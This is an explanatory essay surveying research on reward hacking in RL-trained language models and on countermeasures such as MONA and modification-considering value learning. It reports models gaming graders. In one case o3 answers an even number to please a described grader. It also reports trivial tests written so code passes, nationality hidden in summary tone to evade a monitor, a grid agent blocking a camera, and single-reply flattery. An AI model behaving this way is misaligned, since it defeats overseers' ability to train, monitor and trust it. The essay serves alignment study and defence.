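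A model's outputs can also distort its reward without misleading or changing anybody. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback in its usual form. The model writes several answers to a prompt, raters rank them, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer a with probability

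1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A ranking records which answer was better but not why, so if a model's good answers all share some irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature.

The researchers built a model with this flaw by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.21% of pairs, only the better answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the worse one did. With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

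The raters did not favor the word itself. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time, but the reward model gave the higher score to the one with it in 76.9% of such pairs. The average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. By the formula above, that gap corresponds to a 65% chance that a rater would prefer the answer mentioning AI. Further training raised the share of answers with the word from 19.4% to 100%. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised it from 20% to 60%. This second method also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a concern for self-preservation.

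Alignment tampering of this kind changes the learned reward function, which is stored in a machine, but not necessarily anyone's values. The raters here wanted good answers throughout. In the causal diagrams, the tampering follows the path from the agent's actions to the feedback, then to θ and the reward.

However, repairing the reward model may not be enough. Hahm and colleagues also selected answers with outside reward models that had no bias toward the word. The share of answers containing it still rose because those answers were better. It stopped rising only when the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good. Existing methods for making reward models more robust did not solve the problem without lowering answer quality. Since the researchers created the link between quality and bias on purpose, the experiment can't show how often such links arise in ordinary models.

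*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the general mechanism with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between having the trait and being favored by selection:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)

Here z is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest, and w is the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. Suppose 20% of answers contain a certain word, and training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.4 and of the others by 0.9. The share rises to 0.20 × 1.4 = 0.28. The covariance of w and z is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, which equals the increase.

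The paper's first experiment used a simple policy that chose from a fixed list of actions. Reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, but traits correlated with high quality also became more common, and traits correlated with poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however useful it would have been.

### Do trained models seek reward?

These results are all compatible with Turner's view that reward strengthens habits without becoming a goal. A chatbot that flatters susceptible users may have acquired only a habit of flattery. *Reward is not the optimization target* counts a system as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In Turner's example, such a system would prefer the reward for eating pizza to the pizza itself. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to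 policy-gradient methods that use no model of the world, including PPO, one of the methods Hahm and colleagues used.

A late snapshot of o3 met Turner's standard at least once. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how reliably the model would make that choice.

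Their systematic test, which used invented documents about the grader, was designed to distinguish a habit from a response to what the model believes. A habit of writing code in a certain style should not change when a model reads that graders prefer another style. But a model might change its style because it infers that users share the grader's preference, and an early version of the test failed for this reason. The researchers therefore gave the grader and some other party opposite preferences in one set of documents and swapped them in another. Suppose the copy of the model taught that graders like a certain style uses it 80% of the time, and the copy taught the reverse uses it 30% of the time. The gap in the grader's favor is then 50 percentage points.

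Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew, as they report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work. They trained three copies of an open model, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. A version of the same model that others had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

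On three neutral matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow over o3's training run. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional EU regulation. General obedience to whatever the documents recommended would not produce that difference.

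In the experiment on broken promises, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that graders reward finishing the task. Its behavior changed only when it learned that graders reward honesty. The early snapshot broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

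This is good evidence against the view that training instills only habits that don't depend on the grader, but it does not establish that reward is the model's final goal. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or because approval protects something else it wants, for instance by making retraining less likely. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both motives. The difference would matter once a model had secure control of its reward. A model that wanted approval for its own sake might keep seeking it, while one that used approval to protect another goal would no longer need it.

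Their measurements also apply only to the kinds of task they tested. A related result suggests that context can matter a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2026 trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated widely on graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted attempts to make it "go rogue" as well as the ordinary model did. It gave in when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Its misbehavior had spread to anything that looked like a graded task, but not to its conduct in general.

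Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused training, some models reasoned about oversight so elaborately that researchers had trouble telling whether the models thought they were in training.

The theoretical essay *Physics of RL* proposes that training on a greater variety of tasks makes it more likely to favor reward-seeking over narrower habits. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of task, each with its own trick. Training strengthens each trick only on its own kind of task, but it can strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards on all of them. In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still prevail if the tasks are diverse enough. This is an argument about a simplified model, though it fits Turner's concession about broad training.

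*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurement. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several training setups. If developers can identify the pressure that spreads reward-seeking, they can try to remove that pressure. But someone must first define the trait, and the method can't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same behavior in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motivations that training could favor about equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

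### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Designers can act without settling what models want, by changing which outcomes strengthen a behavior. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step i with everything that follows:

r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …

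MONA credits it only with

r^I_i + r^A_i

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's actual results. A model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. Using a causal influence diagram, the researchers prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. The recommender that *Agent Incentives* proposed, which earns predicted clicks instead of real ones, is a special case.

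They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same supervision. Language models performed the first two tasks in the table, each in two steps, and a simple grid agent performed the third.

| Task | The exploit | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | make the tests correct but trivial | high measured reward, poor programs | lower measured reward, better programs |
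| Summarize a loan application without nationality, then decide from the summary | hide the nationality in the wording | scores above what is possible without nationality | about the best score possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | block the camera and push in two boxes | blocks the camera | pushes in one box |

In the loan data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and both models learned to avoid the penalty. The ordinary model did so by changing its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. It then rejected the English applicant in the next step. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while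 the MONA model's barely changed.

In the grid, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If pushing in one box takes five steps, the honest plan earns 0.95. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes fifteen steps, the exploit earns 1.85, so an agent that adds up future rewards prefers it. When a MONA agent decides whether to block the camera, it considers only the penalty for that step and the overseer's opinion of it.

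The protection depends on keeping real results out of the approval. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan application and used the copy's success as the approval score. The trained model soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries. Decoupled approval seems similar because it also separates feedback from the action taken, but the researchers warn that generating approval this way brings the exploit back.

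MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. A programming model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. By the same theorem, the agent keeps an incentive to make the overseer think well of its present action. Flattery in a single reply can therefore still earn reward, and the therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues needed only one reply. MONA could help more in their advice setting, where the chatbot's reward comes from a rating the user gives after acting on its advice, but only if someone other than the persuaded user judged the advice when the chatbot gave it.

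The method also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize, such as the famous AlphaGo move that Go experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. It also does not guarantee good behavior from a model that has picked up a tendency to cheat elsewhere, since it removes only the incentives to cheat that arise in the training it is applied to.

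### Screening what an agent learns from

Current-reward-function optimization has also become a working algorithm. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, treat every new experience as a possible change to the agent's goals. An experience here is a record of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. Before learning from it, the agent makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it. The agent then scores both copies' behavior by its *present* estimate of return:

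R̂(s_0, a_0) + γ R̂(s_1, a_1) + … + γ^{n−1} R̂(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + γ^n Q̂(s_n, a_n)

R̂ is the agent's learned reward model, and Q̂ is its estimate of the total reward after step n. If learning from an experience would lower the score, the agent discards it. This is the Gödel machine's test with an estimate in place of a proof. Like a TI-considering agent, this agent considers what a changed version of itself would do.

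The guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy. If it is always within ε of the true return, the agent rejects any experience that would make the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would improve it by more than 2ε. With exact simulation, the error is at most

ε_R (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) + γ^n ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in R̂ and Q̂. Take γ = 0.9, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_Q = 1. Looking ahead 10 steps limits the error to about 0.41, and looking ahead 30 steps limits it to about 0.14, because the score then depends less on the poorer estimate.

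Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid tasks and three simulated robots, not on language models. In one grid, a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch makes the agent receive +10 for rocks, although the designers still want diamonds. In the robot tasks, a hidden button or a faulty sensor gave undeserved bonuses. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws in every task. Over ten runs each, the screened learners performed about as well on the intended task as learners trained directly on the true reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

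An alternative is to penalize an agent for straying from a policy known to be safe. The researchers checked whether any penalty strength could make the best honest policy score higher than both the safe policy and the cheating one. In the rocks and diamonds grid, no strength worked in any run, because a penalty heavy enough to stop the cheating also stopped the agent from improving on the safe policy.

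When the researchers froze the reward model after its initial training and skipped the screening, the agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning a good reward model before the agent could cheat. Screening mattered where that model contained errors. In one task, an agent could take a forbidden shortcut while its supervisor was absent, and the agent without screening learned to cheat.

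The agent must begin with examples free of cheating. In the grid tasks, the researchers first let the agent practice with the flaw removed. In one task, 300 training steps of this practice were enough for every run to succeed, but without practice the method did no better than ordinary learning. In the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the flaw. If the initial estimate already assigns high value to the wrong thing, the screening preserves that mistake. One grid contained a bucket that made every square look like a watered tomato, and the method worked there only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that the illusion did not affect.

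When the reward comes from a person's ratings, the screening could cause reward lock-in. Suppose an assistant has learned from Alice that burgers are worth −1, but she then moves in with friends and comes to like burgers. She gives a burger her first good rating. The assistant predicts that learning from this rating would lead it to order more burgers. It scores that future using its old estimate of −1 per burger, so it discards the rating.
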